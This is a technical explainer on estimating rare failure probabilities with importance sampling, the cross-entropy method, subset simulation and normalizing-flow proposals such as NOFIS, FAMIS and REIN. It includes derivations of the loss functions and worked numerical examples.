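# Normalizing flows and variational training for estimating rare failure probabilities

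## Estimating a rare failure probability by importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by simulation. The analyst draws inputs from a distribution under which the event happens often, rather than from their real distribution, and multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the difference. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns a simple random variable, usually a Gaussian one, into a complicated one whose density can still be computed exactly. In recent years researchers have trained flows to serve as the distribution from which the inputs are drawn. Much of this work is in reliability engineering, where the event is the failure of a structure, a vehicle or a control system.

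A vector x collects the uncertain inputs of the system (loads, material strengths, wind gusts), and a density p(x) describes how likely each combination is. A simulator takes x and returns a number g(x), the limit-state function, which is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. The inputs with g(x) ≤ 0 make up the failure region, and the failure probability is the integral of p over that region:

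P_f = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx, where I(x) = 1 if g(x) ≤ 0 and I(x) = 0 otherwise.

The integral rarely has a closed form. It runs over many dimensions, and checking whether a point lies in the failure region requires running the simulator there, which may mean solving a partial differential equation each time. According to Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, the probabilities of interest typically range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ or lower. The failure region may also have several separate parts, called failure modes, as when a beam can break under a large load in either direction.

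### Why plain Monte Carlo is expensive

The obvious estimate is to draw N inputs from p, run the simulator on each, and report the fraction that failed. The number of failures is binomial, so the fraction has variance P_f(1 − P_f)/N. Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the coefficient of variation:

√((1 − P_f)/(N P_f)) ≈ 1/√(N P_f).

Precision therefore depends on N P_f, the expected number of failures. A coefficient of variation of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs at P_f = 10⁻⁶. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) gives the same order of magnitude. At one second per run, 10⁸ runs take more than three years.

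*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) estimates the probability that the shortest path across a network of five links with random, exponentially distributed lengths exceeds a fixed threshold. Plain Monte Carlo with 10⁸ samples gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 0.03, as the formula predicts. This took about 6,350 seconds on a processor of the time, even though simulating each sample requires little more than adding a few numbers.

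First- and second-order reliability methods avoid most of the sampling by replacing the boundary of the failure region with a simple surface fitted at its most probable point. Surrogate methods do so by replacing the simulator with a fast approximation trained on selected runs. Helal and Elvira note that the local approximation can lose accuracy when the boundary bends strongly or when there are several separated failure modes, and that a surrogate's accuracy is limited by its training points near the boundary. Importance sampling keeps the real simulator and changes the distribution from which samples are drawn.

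### The estimator and its optimal proposal

Let q be any density from which it is easy to sample. In this setting q is the proposal. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by q gives

P_f = ∫ I(x) (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx,

which is an average over q instead of over p. The estimator draws x₁, …, x_N independently from q and computes

P̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

If q makes a failure fifty times more common than p does, each such failure is weighted by one fiftieth. The estimator is unbiased if q(x) > 0 for every failure x with p(x) > 0. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) states this condition as the support of q containing the failure region. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, set the stronger condition that q cover the whole support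 of p. This is sufficient but not necessary, since safe inputs contribute nothing to the sum.

Unbiasedness is a fairly weak reassurance. It concerns the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and one run can still land far from P_f. How far depends on the variance:

Var(P̂) = (1/N) (∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − P_f²).

The integral is large if q is small in a region where the system fails and p is appreciable, and it can even diverge. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

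By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the integral is never smaller than P_f². It equals P_f² exactly when q is proportional to p inside the failure region and zero outside, which gives the optimal proposal:

q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/P_f.

Under q* every sample is a failure and every weight equals P_f, so the estimator has zero variance and a single sample gives P_f. But nobody can use q* directly, because its formula has the unknown P_f in the denominator and the weights cannot be computed without it. Sampling from q* is also hard, because it requires finding failures in their true proportions. Markov chain methods can sometimes do that without knowing P_f, but Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, point out that the draws are no longer independent and the standard unbiased estimator no longer applies.

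What remains is to choose q from some workable family and bring it close to q*. Substituting q* into the variance formula shows what "close" ought to mean:

(coefficient of variation)² = (1/N) (∫ q*(x)²/q(x) dx − 1).

The quantity in brackets is the chi-squared divergence of q* from q, which is zero when q = q*. The number of runs needed for 10% precision is 100 times this divergence. For plain Monte Carlo, where q = p, the divergence equals 1/P_f − 1.

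### The cross-entropy method and subset simulation

Estimating the chi-squared divergence from samples is itself a noisy business, and most methods minimise something tamer. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed from 1997 onwards, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to a parametric proposal q(x; v). The term that involves only q* does not depend on the parameters v, and P_f is a constant factor, so the task reduces to

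maximise ∫ I(x) p(x) log q(x; v) dx over v.

This is maximum-likelihood fitting to failures, and P_f no longer appears in it. If failures are rare enough, the first batch of samples will contain none, so there will be nothing to fit. The method avoids this problem by using a sequence of easier events.

The Gaussian version of the cross-entropy method starts with q₀ = p, draws perhaps a thousand inputs, and runs the simulator on each. It then sets an intermediate level γ so that a fixed share of the samples, typically between 1% and 10%, has g(x) ≤ γ. The mean and covariance of these elite samples, each weighted by p(x)/q(x), where q is the proposal that produced it, become the mean and covariance of the new Gaussian. The new Gaussian is closer to the failure region, so the next batch reaches a more extreme level. When the level reaches zero, a last refit gives the final proposal, and a fresh,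 usually larger batch drawn from it gives the estimate.

On the five-link network, with exponential distributions in place of the Gaussian, De Boer and colleagues needed five rounds of 1,000 samples. A final batch of 10⁵ samples then gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, again with a relative error of 0.03, in about three seconds. Plain Monte Carlo used roughly a thousand times as many samples for the same precision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how the method has been used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The later improved cross-entropy method replaces the all-or-nothing indicator with a smooth function of g that sharpens each round. Gao and Karniadakis explain that every sample then contributes to the refit.

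Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, also works through intermediate levels but fits no proposal. It writes the failure region as the last of a nested sequence of events F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F_m, where Fᵢ is the event that g(x) ≤ γᵢ and the last level is zero, and uses the identity

P_f = P(F₁) P(F₂ | F₁) … P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

Subset simulation, a standard baseline for flow-based methods, writes a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes a product of six factors of 0.1, each of which a modest sample can estimate. Plain Monte Carlo estimates the first factor. For each later factor, the samples that reached the previous level start Markov chains that move through the inputs according to p but reject any step that leaves the current event. Like the cross-entropy method, subset simulation sets each level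 from the current samples. It treats the simulator as a black box and computes no importance weights. However, the samples within a chain are correlated, and a chain that starts in one failure mode may never reach another.

### Failures in two opposite directions

A single Gaussian can match q* poorly, even in one dimension. For example, if the input x is standard normal and the system fails when |x| > 4, then P_f = 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. Lorek and colleagues prove that the Gaussian closest to q* in the cross-entropy sense has the same mean and covariance as the failures. The failures are symmetric about zero, so the fitted mean is zero, where p is highest and nothing fails. The Gaussian has to be broad to reach both sides, with a variance of about 17.9. About two thirds of its samples are then safe, and many of the rest fall far out in the tails, where p is negligible.

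In one dimension, the best single Gaussian is acceptable. By the variance formula, it needs about 1,750 runs for 10% precision, compared with 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo. A mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, one centred in each tail at ±4.23, needs about 450. The gap between the single Gaussian and the mixture widens as the number of failure directions grows. With ten independent inputs and failure whenever any of them exceeds 4 in absolute value, there are twenty failure modes. The best single Gaussian then needs about 10,000 runs, while a mixture with one component per mode still needs about 450.

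Missing part of the failure region is worse than wasting samples. Suppose the Gaussian drifts to one side during fitting and ends up centred at 4.23 with unit variance. It still assigns positive density to the left tail, so the estimator is formally unbiased, but the chance of drawing a sample below −4 is around 10⁻¹⁶. In practice every run gives an estimate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. With 10,000 samples the observed coefficient of variation is about 2%, which looks excellent. The left tail is a missed failure mode because the proposal gives it so little probability that a run draws no samples there, and the error can't be detected from the samples alone.

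Mixtures of Gaussians are the traditional proposal, but the analyst must choose the number of components before knowing how many failure modes there are. Gao and Karniadakis start with twenty and prune the redundant ones during fitting. They add that in high dimensions, the Gaussian proposals of the standard cross-entropy method collapse onto a thin shell and become numerically unstable. Real failure regions may also be curved. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) notes that classical methods work with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Inputs are often non-Gaussian, so engineers transform them first, which can bend a straight boundary. Helal and Elvira observe that a Gaussian mixture may need many components and many local updates to follow a curved shape.

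### Normalizing flows as proposals

A flow gets its flexibility by deforming one simple distribution instead of adding up many. Let u be a vector of the same dimension D as x, drawn from a simple base density b(u), usually a standard Gaussian, and let T be a differentiable map with a differentiable inverse. Then x = T(u) has the density

q(x) = b(u)/|det J_T(u)|, with u = T⁻¹(x),

where J_T is the Jacobian, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of T. This is the change-of-variables formula. The determinant measures how much T stretches volume near u. If T expands a small neighbourhood to three times its volume, the same probability spreads over three times the space, and the density falls to a third.

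For an arbitrary map the determinant costs on the order of D³ operations, too many to repeat for every sample when D is large. Flow architectures keep that cost down by design. In an affine coupling layer, the building block of the widely used RealNVP flow, the coordinates split into two groups, u₁ and u₂. The layer copies u₁ and then rescales and shifts u₂ by amounts that depend on u₁:

x₁ = u₁

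x₂ = u₂ ⊙ exp(s(u₁)) + t(u₁)

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and s and t are neural networks of any kind. Inverting the layer never requires inverting these networks, because their argument u₁ is still available as x₁:

u₁ = x₁

u₂ = (x₂ − t(x₁)) ⊙ exp(−s(x₁))

In the Jacobian, the block for x₁ against u₁ is the identity matrix and the block for x₁ against u₂ is zero. The block for x₂ against u₂ is diagonal with entries exp(sⱼ(u₁)). A block for x₂ against u₁ also exists, and it contains the derivatives of s and t, but the matrix is triangular and this block has no effect on the determinant, which is simply

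det J = exp(Σⱼ sⱼ(u₁)).

Computing the layer's log-determinant takes one sum. For example, in two dimensions with s = 0 and t(u₁) = u₁², the layer bends a round Gaussian cloud into a parabola-shaped band, and the determinant is 1 everywhere.

One layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged and can transform the others only in limited ways. In *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) describe the usual remedy, which is to stack several layers and reorder the coordinates between them so that every coordinate is transformed and the groups interact. The composition is still invertible, and its log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

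Importance sampling requires independent draws from the proposal q and the value of q at each draw. A flow provides both, generating each draw by sampling u and applying T. Many generative networks produce samples but no density. The density is needed because any error in q(x) carries into the weight p(x)/q(x) and biases the estimate. Papamakarios and colleagues point out that masked autoregressive flows, which transform each coordinate as a function of all the earlier ones, are about D times slower in one direction than in the other. Coupling layers are equally fast in both directions. Speed in each direction matters because producing new samples uses T, while fitting a flow to stored failures uses T⁻¹.

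### Two divergences and a short history

To train a flow, one adjusts the weights of the networks s and t until q comes close to q*. The two usual measures of closeness are both Kullback–Leibler divergences and differ in the order of their arguments. The reverse KL averages over the proposal's own samples:

KL(q‖q*) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/q*(x)) dx.

The forward KL averages over failures, and it is the quantity that the cross-entropy method minimises:

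KL(q*‖q) = ∫ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q(x)) dx.

The reverse and forward KL divergences are each zero only when q = q*. For any other q they penalise different errors, and researchers often call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering.

Papamakarios and colleagues trace the term "normalizing flow" to Tabak and Turner in 2013 and credit the coupling layer to Dinh and colleagues, who introduced a scalable architecture built from such layers in 2015. That same year, Rezende and Mohamed brought flows into variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior known only up to a constant. The density q* is also known only up to a constant, since I(x) p(x) is computable and P_f is not. In 2019 Müller and colleagues used flows for importance sampling in computer graphics. Their networks learned which light paths contribute most to an image, and their coupling layers used piecewise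 linear and quadratic maps instead of affine ones.

Researchers extended flow-based proposals to rare events in the 2020s. Helal and Elvira list several earlier methods, including REIN, which learns a near-optimal proposal for reliability problems, and FlowRES, which samples rare transition paths. A third, NOFIS, comes from *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*. It takes the idea of nested events from subset simulation and trains a sequence of flow-based proposals that move step by step towards the failure region. Helal and Elvira argue that most of these methods rely on a single flow or on several flows with uncoordinated searches, which makes it hard to cover separated failure modes. Their own method, FAMIS, sends a mixture of Gaussians through one shared flow and pushes the components apart during training. Lorek and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture first and add a flow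 only as an optional last refinement, because their guarantee of finite variance covers the mixture but not the flow.

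## Training a flow on its own samples

Variational training starts without any failure data. The flow draws a batch of inputs, the simulator computes g for each one, and an optimiser adjusts the flow's networks to bring the flow closer to the optimal proposal q*, as measured by the reverse KL divergence. This divergence needs samples only from the flow.

### The loss and the smooth gate

Let θ stand for all the adjustable weights in the flow's map T. Putting x = T(u) and the change-of-variables formula into the reverse KL gives

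KL(q‖q*) = E[log b(u) − log|det J_T(u)| − log p(T(u)) − log I(T(u))] + log P_f,

where the expectation runs over draws u from the base density b. The first term and log P_f do not depend on θ, so the optimiser can ignore them. Only T appears, never its inverse, because each x comes with the u that produced it.

The last term inside the brackets, the logarithm of the failure indicator, causes the trouble. It is 0 for a failure and minus infinity for a safe input, so a single safe sample makes the loss infinite. If every sample is a failure, the term vanishes and the rest is KL(q‖p) plus a constant. This is smallest when q = p, so the next update moves the flow back towards ordinary inputs. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, the paper that introduced NOFIS, makes both points. In both cases, the batch gives the optimiser no information about the direction of the failure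 region.

The usual remedy is a smooth gate, a strictly positive function of g that stands in for the indicator during training. NOFIS uses

s(x) = exp(−τ max(g(x) − a, 0)),

where a is a level, equal to zero for the real failure event, and τ is called the temperature (although here a larger τ makes the gate steeper). The flow then aims at the gated target p(x)s(x)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes it integrate to one. Up to constants, the loss becomes

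L = KL(q‖p) + τ E_q[max(g(x) − a, 0)].

The first term keeps the samples plausible under the input density. The second penalizes each safe sample in proportion to its distance from failure, measured by g. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023), who use the same gate with a = 0, describe this term as a penalty added to an ordinary loss. They also note that the minimum value of the loss is −log Z. With a steep gate, this is close to −log P_f, or about 13.8 for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

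The gate helps only if g measures how close a sample is to failure. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, every safe sample gets the same penalty, so comparing safe samples gives the optimiser no information.

The right steepness for the gate depends on how fast p falls off. Suppose x is standard normal and the system fails when x ≥ 4, so that g(x) = 4 − x. On the safe side, the gated target is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + τx), which is a Gaussian centred at τ and cut off at 4. With τ = 1, the target peaks at x = 1 and 99.9% of its mass is safe. With τ = 10, it peaks at the boundary and 41% of its mass is safe, and with τ = 100 only 4% is safe. With a flow that matched the target perfectly, estimating the failure probability to 10% precision would take about 95,000 runs at τ = 1, about 70 at τ = 10 and about 4 at τ = 100. The estimate still uses the true indicator, so a soft gate adds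 variance but no bias.

Very steep gates also cause problems, because they make the penalties on safe samples huge and the target nearly discontinuous at the boundary. In three engineering tests of NOFIS (an operational amplifier, a charge pump and a photonic splitter), the error stayed fairly steady for τ between 10 and 200 and rose at the extremes. These values apply to another problem only if g has a similar scale, since τ multiplies g.

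Helal and Elvira use a logistic sigmoid in FAMIS, their mixture method:

s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(κ(g(x) − a))).

Its logarithm falls linearly in g far from failure, so it acts much like the exponential gate there. They increase κ during training to a maximum between 10 and 25 and warn that larger values can destabilise training, particularly when there are several failure modes.

### NOFIS, level by level

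A gate placed directly at the final event can give a very rough start. The two-disc example from *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* shows the scale of the problem. It has two standard Gaussian inputs, and

g(x₁, x₂) = min[(x₁ + 3.8)² + (x₂ + 3.8)², (x₁ − 3.8)² + (x₂ − 3.8)²] − 1.

The failure region consists of two discs of radius 1, centred at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8), and P_f is 4.74 × 10⁻⁶. At the origin, where p is highest, g is about 27.9. With a = 0 and τ = 10, the penalty for a sample there is 279, while the loss of a perfect flow is about 12. Setting a = 26 reduces the penalty to 19.

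NOFIS therefore works through M nested events {g(x) ≤ a_m}, with levels a₁ > a₂ > … > a_M = 0, as in subset simulation. It takes the input density p itself as the base density b and gives each level its own block of K layers. For each level, the algorithm does the following:

1. It appends K new layers to the flow. They start close to the identity map, so at first they pass on the samples of the previous level almost unchanged.
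2. It draws N inputs from p, sends them through all the layers so far, and runs the simulator at the N outputs.
3. It computes the loss L with a = a_m and updates the new layers only. The layers from earlier levels stay frozen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for E rounds and moves on to the next level.

After the last level, the algorithm draws N_IS samples from the complete flow and computes the importance sampling estimate. Since the base density is p, the weight of each sample x = T(u) is p(x)|det J_T(u)|/p(u).

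The schedule is gradual so that, once the flow has settled on {g ≤ a₁}, a good share of its samples already lies inside the next event when training on that event begins. The paper advises choosing a₁ so that the first event has a probability above about 0.1. Each later level should cut the probability by roughly a factor of ten, so an event with probability 10⁻ˣ needs about x levels.

The procedure takes M·E·N + N_IS simulator runs. On a restricted budget, the two-disc problem used four levels, 20 rounds and batches of 400, for a total of 32,000 training runs, plus a few dozen runs for the estimate. The amplifier used five levels, 20 rounds, batches of 400 and a final 5,000 draws, or 45,000 runs in total. Training takes most of the budget because every round simulates a fresh batch instead of reusing old runs.

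With an unrestricted budget, the two-disc example used the levels 26, 15, 8, 3 and 0, with eight coupling layers for each step. The event {g ≤ a} is a pair of discs of radius √(a + 1), so the radii shrink from 5.2 to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Within each disc, p is largest on the side that faces the origin, so the optimal proposal is shaped like two thin leaves. Plots of the intermediate flows show both leaves moving outwards as the radii shrink.

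The probabilities of these five events under p are roughly 0.8, 0.14, 0.012, 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The last two steps cut the probability by factors of about 30 and 90, well beyond the recommended ten. Training still succeeded, but it used 400 rounds of 1,000 samples per level, or two million simulator runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for 10% precision. With 32,000 runs, the flow still found both leaves but reproduced them more crudely. The example is also easy in that the first event covers most of p on both sides of the origin, so the flow has samples near both discs from the beginning and only needs to avoid losing one.

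The user of NOFIS fixes all the levels in advance, which the paper names as the method's main limitation. The cross-entropy method and subset simulation instead set each level from the current samples. A NOFIS user who does not know how g is distributed would have to find suitable levels by trial runs, and the formula for the computation required does not include these runs.

### Variants that failed, and the case for reverse KL

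*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* describes several variants of this procedure. One trains all M·K layers at once on the final event alone, with no intermediate levels. Another also trains all the layers at once but minimises the average of the losses at the M levels. The paper reports that neither worked properly but gives no error figures for them. A third variant keeps the levels but lets the earlier layers continue to train, which needed more computation and did no better than freezing them. Increasing the number of levels to nine did not consistently improve the results either.

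Forward KL did worse than reverse KL in the same experiments. The forward KL averages over the gated target, from which nobody can draw samples directly, so the paper samples from the flow and reweights. With r(x) for the ratio of the gated target to q(x), the loss is

(1/N) Σ r(xᵢ) log r(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn from q.

Flows trained on this loss did not train properly. The paper's explanation is that the loss has a trivial solution. If the flow puts its samples where the gated target is almost zero, each r is close to zero, and so is r log r. The computed loss is then near zero, as it would be for a perfect flow, even though the true forward KL is very large.

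This objection is sound for that particular loss, but it does not apply to forward KL in general. The trivial solution exists because the optimiser can reduce the weights r by changing q. The cross-entropy method fixes the weights before it fits the proposal, so moving the proposal away from the heavily weighted samples would worsen the likelihood. The experiment does show that reweighting from a flow's own samples can go wrong without this showing in the training loss.

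Reverse KL has a corresponding blind spot, in that the loss contains no contribution from a failure mode where the flow draws nothing.

### Training directly on the rare event

Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese published their method in the same year and used no intermediate levels. They minimise reverse KL with the exponential gate at the final event from the first update, and they keep the steepness at τ = 100 throughout. Their coupling layers use a five-parameter rational function instead of the affine map.

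*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* cites this work as an example of the harder route, because a flow aimed at a very rare event almost never draws a failure at first (the cold start problem). This argument needs some qualification, because the gate penalizes safe samples according to g, and even a sample far from failure has a direction in which its penalty decreases. A batch without failures can therefore train the flow, provided that the slope of g leads toward failure. The levels keep the penalty moderate and the distance to travel short.

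Most of the events that Gibson and colleagues tested are not very rare. They include a normal variable exceeding 3 (probability 0.00135), a sum of two exponential variables exceeding 10 (0.0005), and the shortest path through a five-link network using the middle link (0.035). The highest-dimensional example is a financial option on the average price of a stock, with 88 random inputs. They estimated the probability that the discounted payoff reaches 14 as 0.00158, with a relative error of 0.46% from 10,000 samples, compared with 21% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples.

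One of their examples involves an extremely rare event. A particle on a random walk must pass through one of two slits in a barrier and reach a screen ten standard deviations of its ordinary motion away. With 100, 500 and 1,000 random inputs, between 90% and 92% of the paths drawn from the trained flow succeeded. However, the base density here was a mixture of two Gaussians, one for paths heading up and to the right and the other for paths heading down and to the right. The user therefore had to know beforehand that there were two failure modes and roughly where they lay. The success rate is also a limited test, since a flow that sent every path through the same slit could achieve the same rate.

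The comparisons with plain Monte Carlo leave out the evaluations of g used in training. For the normal variable above 3, the trained flow needed about 376 samples for a relative error of 1%, while plain Monte Carlo would need 7.4 million. But training took 30,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or 30 million evaluations. The exponential example took a billion, which would take more than thirty years on a simulator that needs a second per run. This much training is acceptable when g is a short formula and the aim is to study how the rare event comes about, which was much of the purpose here. In the option example, samples from the flow showed that most of the rise in the stock price came in the first three quarters of the period.

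So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Direct training worked on moderately rare events when it used a very large number of fast evaluations, and on one extremely rare event when the base density was placed by hand. NOFIS addresses rarer events with tens of thousands of runs, and its paper reports little advantage over plain Monte Carlo when P_f is above 10⁻⁴.

REIN is like NOFIS in this respect. *Learning Importance Sampling Distributions via Normalizing Flows to Estimate Rare-Event Failure Probabilities* (Dasgupta and Johnson, 2023) presented the approach at an earthquake engineering conference, with tests on problems with failure probabilities down to the order of 10⁻⁷. The journal paper, *REIN*, defines the training objective as the reverse KL from the flow to a modified version of q* that is updated sequentially during training. As in NOFIS, the base density is the input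 density p.

Helal and Elvira combine two kinds of annealing. They gradually lower the level a, starting for example from 5, and they raise the whole gated target to the power 1/γ, where γ falls from 20 to 1. For a Gaussian p, a power of 1/20 widens the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5, so the early target spreads over much of the space where failures might lie. NOFIS anneals only the level. Helal and Elvira recommend spending 85% to 90% of the iterations on annealing, which they say agrees with the findings of the work on REIN.

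### Derivatives of the simulator

The optimiser needs the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. For a safe sample x = T(u), the penalty is τ(g(T(u)) − a), and by the chain rule its gradient is

τ ∇g(x) · ∂T(u)/∂θ.

The factor ∂T/∂θ comes from the flow and takes little compute. The factor ∇g(x) is the derivative of the simulator's output with respect to all of its inputs. The optimiser uses it to find the direction that moves the sample closer to failure.

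This factor is no obstacle for Gibson and colleagues, because g is an explicit formula in all their examples and standard software can differentiate it automatically. But g has to be designed with some care, as in the random walk example. A path either passes through a slit or doesn't, so they define g using the distance from the path to the nearer slit at the barrier and the distance from its furthest point to the screen. If a path never reaches the barrier, only the distance to the screen counts, so the optimiser can first move the path to the right without having to direct it at a slit.

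In engineering, gradients of g are often unavailable. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) treats g as a black box that provides no gradient information. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* also calls its simulators expensive black boxes, yet its algorithm backpropagates through a loss that contains g, and the paper does not explain where the derivatives come from. If the software treated g(x) as a constant, the penalty would have no gradient, only KL(q‖p) would remain, and the flow would stay at p. Since the trained flows did reach the failure regions, the experiments must have used derivatives of g or some substitute for them.

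In five of the ten benchmark problems, g is a mathematical test function, which is easy to differentiate automatically. The photonic splitter comes from a study of adjoint methods, which compute all the derivatives of a simulation with about as much computation as one additional run, however many inputs there are. It is less clear how easily derivatives can be obtained for the amplifier and the charge pump. This matters because *NOFIS* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the method specifically as a tool for rare failures of integrated circuits.

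Without adjoints or automatic differentiation, the general fallback is to estimate gradients by finite differences, changing one input at a time and rerunning the simulator. With D inputs, each gradient then takes D + 1 runs instead of one. The amplifier has five inputs, so its 40,000 training runs would become 240,000. Another NOFIS test has 62 inputs that perturb the parameters of an image-recognition network, and its 8,000 training runs would become about 504,000. The formula M·E·N + N_IS counts one run per sample in all cases, so comparisons with subset simulation, which uses only the values of g, are uncertain for any simulator that does not supply derivatives.

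It is possible to minimise reverse KL without ∇g. Helal and Elvira draw their training samples from a fixed mixture Ψ of the current flow proposal and a broad distribution, and rewrite the reverse KL as an average over those samples. With t(x) for the annealed target, it is

E_Ψ[(q(x)/Ψ(x)) (log q(x) − log t(x))].

When θ changes, the samples no longer move, and only the flow's density q(x) at each sample changes. Training therefore needs the value of g(x) but not its gradient, so the simulator can be a black box. Each update raises the density at samples that scored well and lowers it at samples that scored badly.

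Without ∇g, the gradient estimate is noisier. For example, let q be a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and unit variance, and suppose that g falls linearly and the system fails four units above the mean. A single sample with ∇g gives the exact gradient of the average g with respect to μ. Using only values of g at samples from q, estimating this gradient to 10% precision takes about 1,800 samples. Subtracting the average of g first, a standard trick, reduces this to about 200. The gap tends to widen with the number of inputs, because each run gives only one value of g from which to estimate the gradient for every input.

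Helal and Elvira recommend 100 simulator runs per iteration and at least 1,000 iterations, so training takes at least 100,000 runs. That is two to three times as many as a typical NOFIS experiment uses by its paper's count, but less than half as many as the amplifier would need with finite differences.

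## Training a flow on weighted failure samples

An analyst who already has some failures can fit the flow to them by maximum likelihood, much as one fits a Gaussian. The failures can come from one or more earlier proposals, provided that each failure carries an importance weight. This fit minimises the forward KL and does not use the simulator's derivatives.

### The weighted likelihood

Write q_θ for the density of the flow with adjustable weights θ. As in the cross-entropy method, minimising the forward KL means maximising ∫ I(x) p(x) log q_θ(x) dx. Multiplying and dividing by q_old, the density of the earlier proposal, turns this integral into an average over samples from that proposal:

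E[I(x) (p(x)/q_old(x)) log q_θ(x)], with x drawn from q_old.

The loss for N samples from q_old is therefore

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) wᵢ log q_θ(xᵢ), with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q_old(xᵢ).

This is the cross-entropy update with a flow in place of the Gaussian. A Gaussian has a closed-form solution, but a flow has none, so an optimiser improves θ step by step. At each step it sends the stored failures back through the inverse map T⁻¹ to compute log q_θ, and follows the gradient

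∇L = −(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) wᵢ ∇log q_θ(xᵢ).

The samples stay fixed, as in FAMIS, and g only determines which of them are failures. The loss therefore works even with a simulator that returns only pass or fail, once some failures are available.

Reusing fixed samples also saves simulator runs. Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025), in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, fit the parameters of a biochemical oscillator model to time-series data, where each evaluation requires integrating a system of differential equations. They compute a batch's weights once and take many gradient steps on it, whereas NOFIS simulates a new batch for every update. Too much reuse risks overfitting, because a flow with thousands of trainable parameters can raise the likelihood of a few hundred stored failures by concentrating density on those points.

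The weights also correct for an uneven proposal. Suppose again that x is standard normal and the system fails when |x| > 4. Let the earlier proposal draw 90% of its samples from a unit-variance Gaussian at 4.23 and 10% from one at −4.23. A batch of 1,000 then contains about 532 failures on the right and 59 on the left. Each failure on the left has nine times the weight of its mirror image on the right, so both sides have the same total weight in the loss, and the fit moves towards the correct even split. But if the earlier proposal draws no samples on the left, there are none to reweight, and the fit moves all the density to the right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighted forward loss can fail to penalise errors where the proposal is small. The forward KL is called "mode-covering" because the exact integral penalises a fit that misses any mode, but an estimate from samples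 only does so for modes that appear in the batch.

The flow can also learn from its own current samples, with q_old equal to q_θ when sampling. The optimiser must then treat the weights as constants to avoid the problem that the forward-KL variant of NOFIS had. Otherwise each sample adds a term wᵢ log q_θ(xᵢ) ∇log q_θ(xᵢ), which is not part of the gradient of the forward KL. *Accelerating HEP simulations with Neural Importance Sampling* (2024), a particle physics paper, contains a general warning that the gradient of an estimated loss may not be an estimate of the true loss's gradient.

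### Getting the first failures

A batch without failures gives a loss of zero for every θ, so this method too can't start learning until a batch contains a failure. The cross-entropy method addresses this with intermediate levels set from the samples. Wang and colleagues instead anneal the target. In their Bayesian problem, the target is the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β, which grows from 0 to 1. The counterpart for failure probabilities is p(x)s(x)^β, where s is a smooth gate. With the exponential gate of NOFIS, this amounts to replacing the steepness τ with βτ. The hard indicator can't be annealed this way, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

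The schedule for β follows from the effective sample size, a measure of how even the weights are:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size n_eff equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls to about 1 when a single weight dominates. Each increase in β lowers n_eff, and further training raises it again. When a moving average of n_eff exceeds a threshold, the algorithm solves for the next β that would reduce n_eff on the existing samples to 95% of its current value. The algorithm therefore takes smaller steps automatically where the path is difficult.

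Wang and colleagues reuse samples from earlier flows by treating them as draws from one mixture of all the flows that produced them, and put the density of that mixture in the denominator of each weight. Updating the weights takes extra density evaluations but no simulator runs. They also tried combining the forward loss with the reverse loss and with Markov chain sampling, but no combination did better on their problem than the forward loss alone.

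### Aiming at the variance itself

A flow can also minimise the chi-squared divergence, and with it the variance of the estimator, instead of the forward KL. The part of the variance that depends on the proposal is ∫ I(x)p(x)²/q_θ(x) dx. Its gradient, written as an average over the flow's own samples, is

−E[I(x) w(x)² ∇log q_θ(x)], with w(x) = p(x)/q_θ(x).

For the forward KL, the corresponding gradient is −E[I(x) w(x) ∇log q_θ(x)], up to the factor 1/P_f. It differs from the other loss's gradient only in that the weight is not squared. Müller and colleagues compared the two losses in their computer graphics paper *Neural Importance Sampling* (2018).

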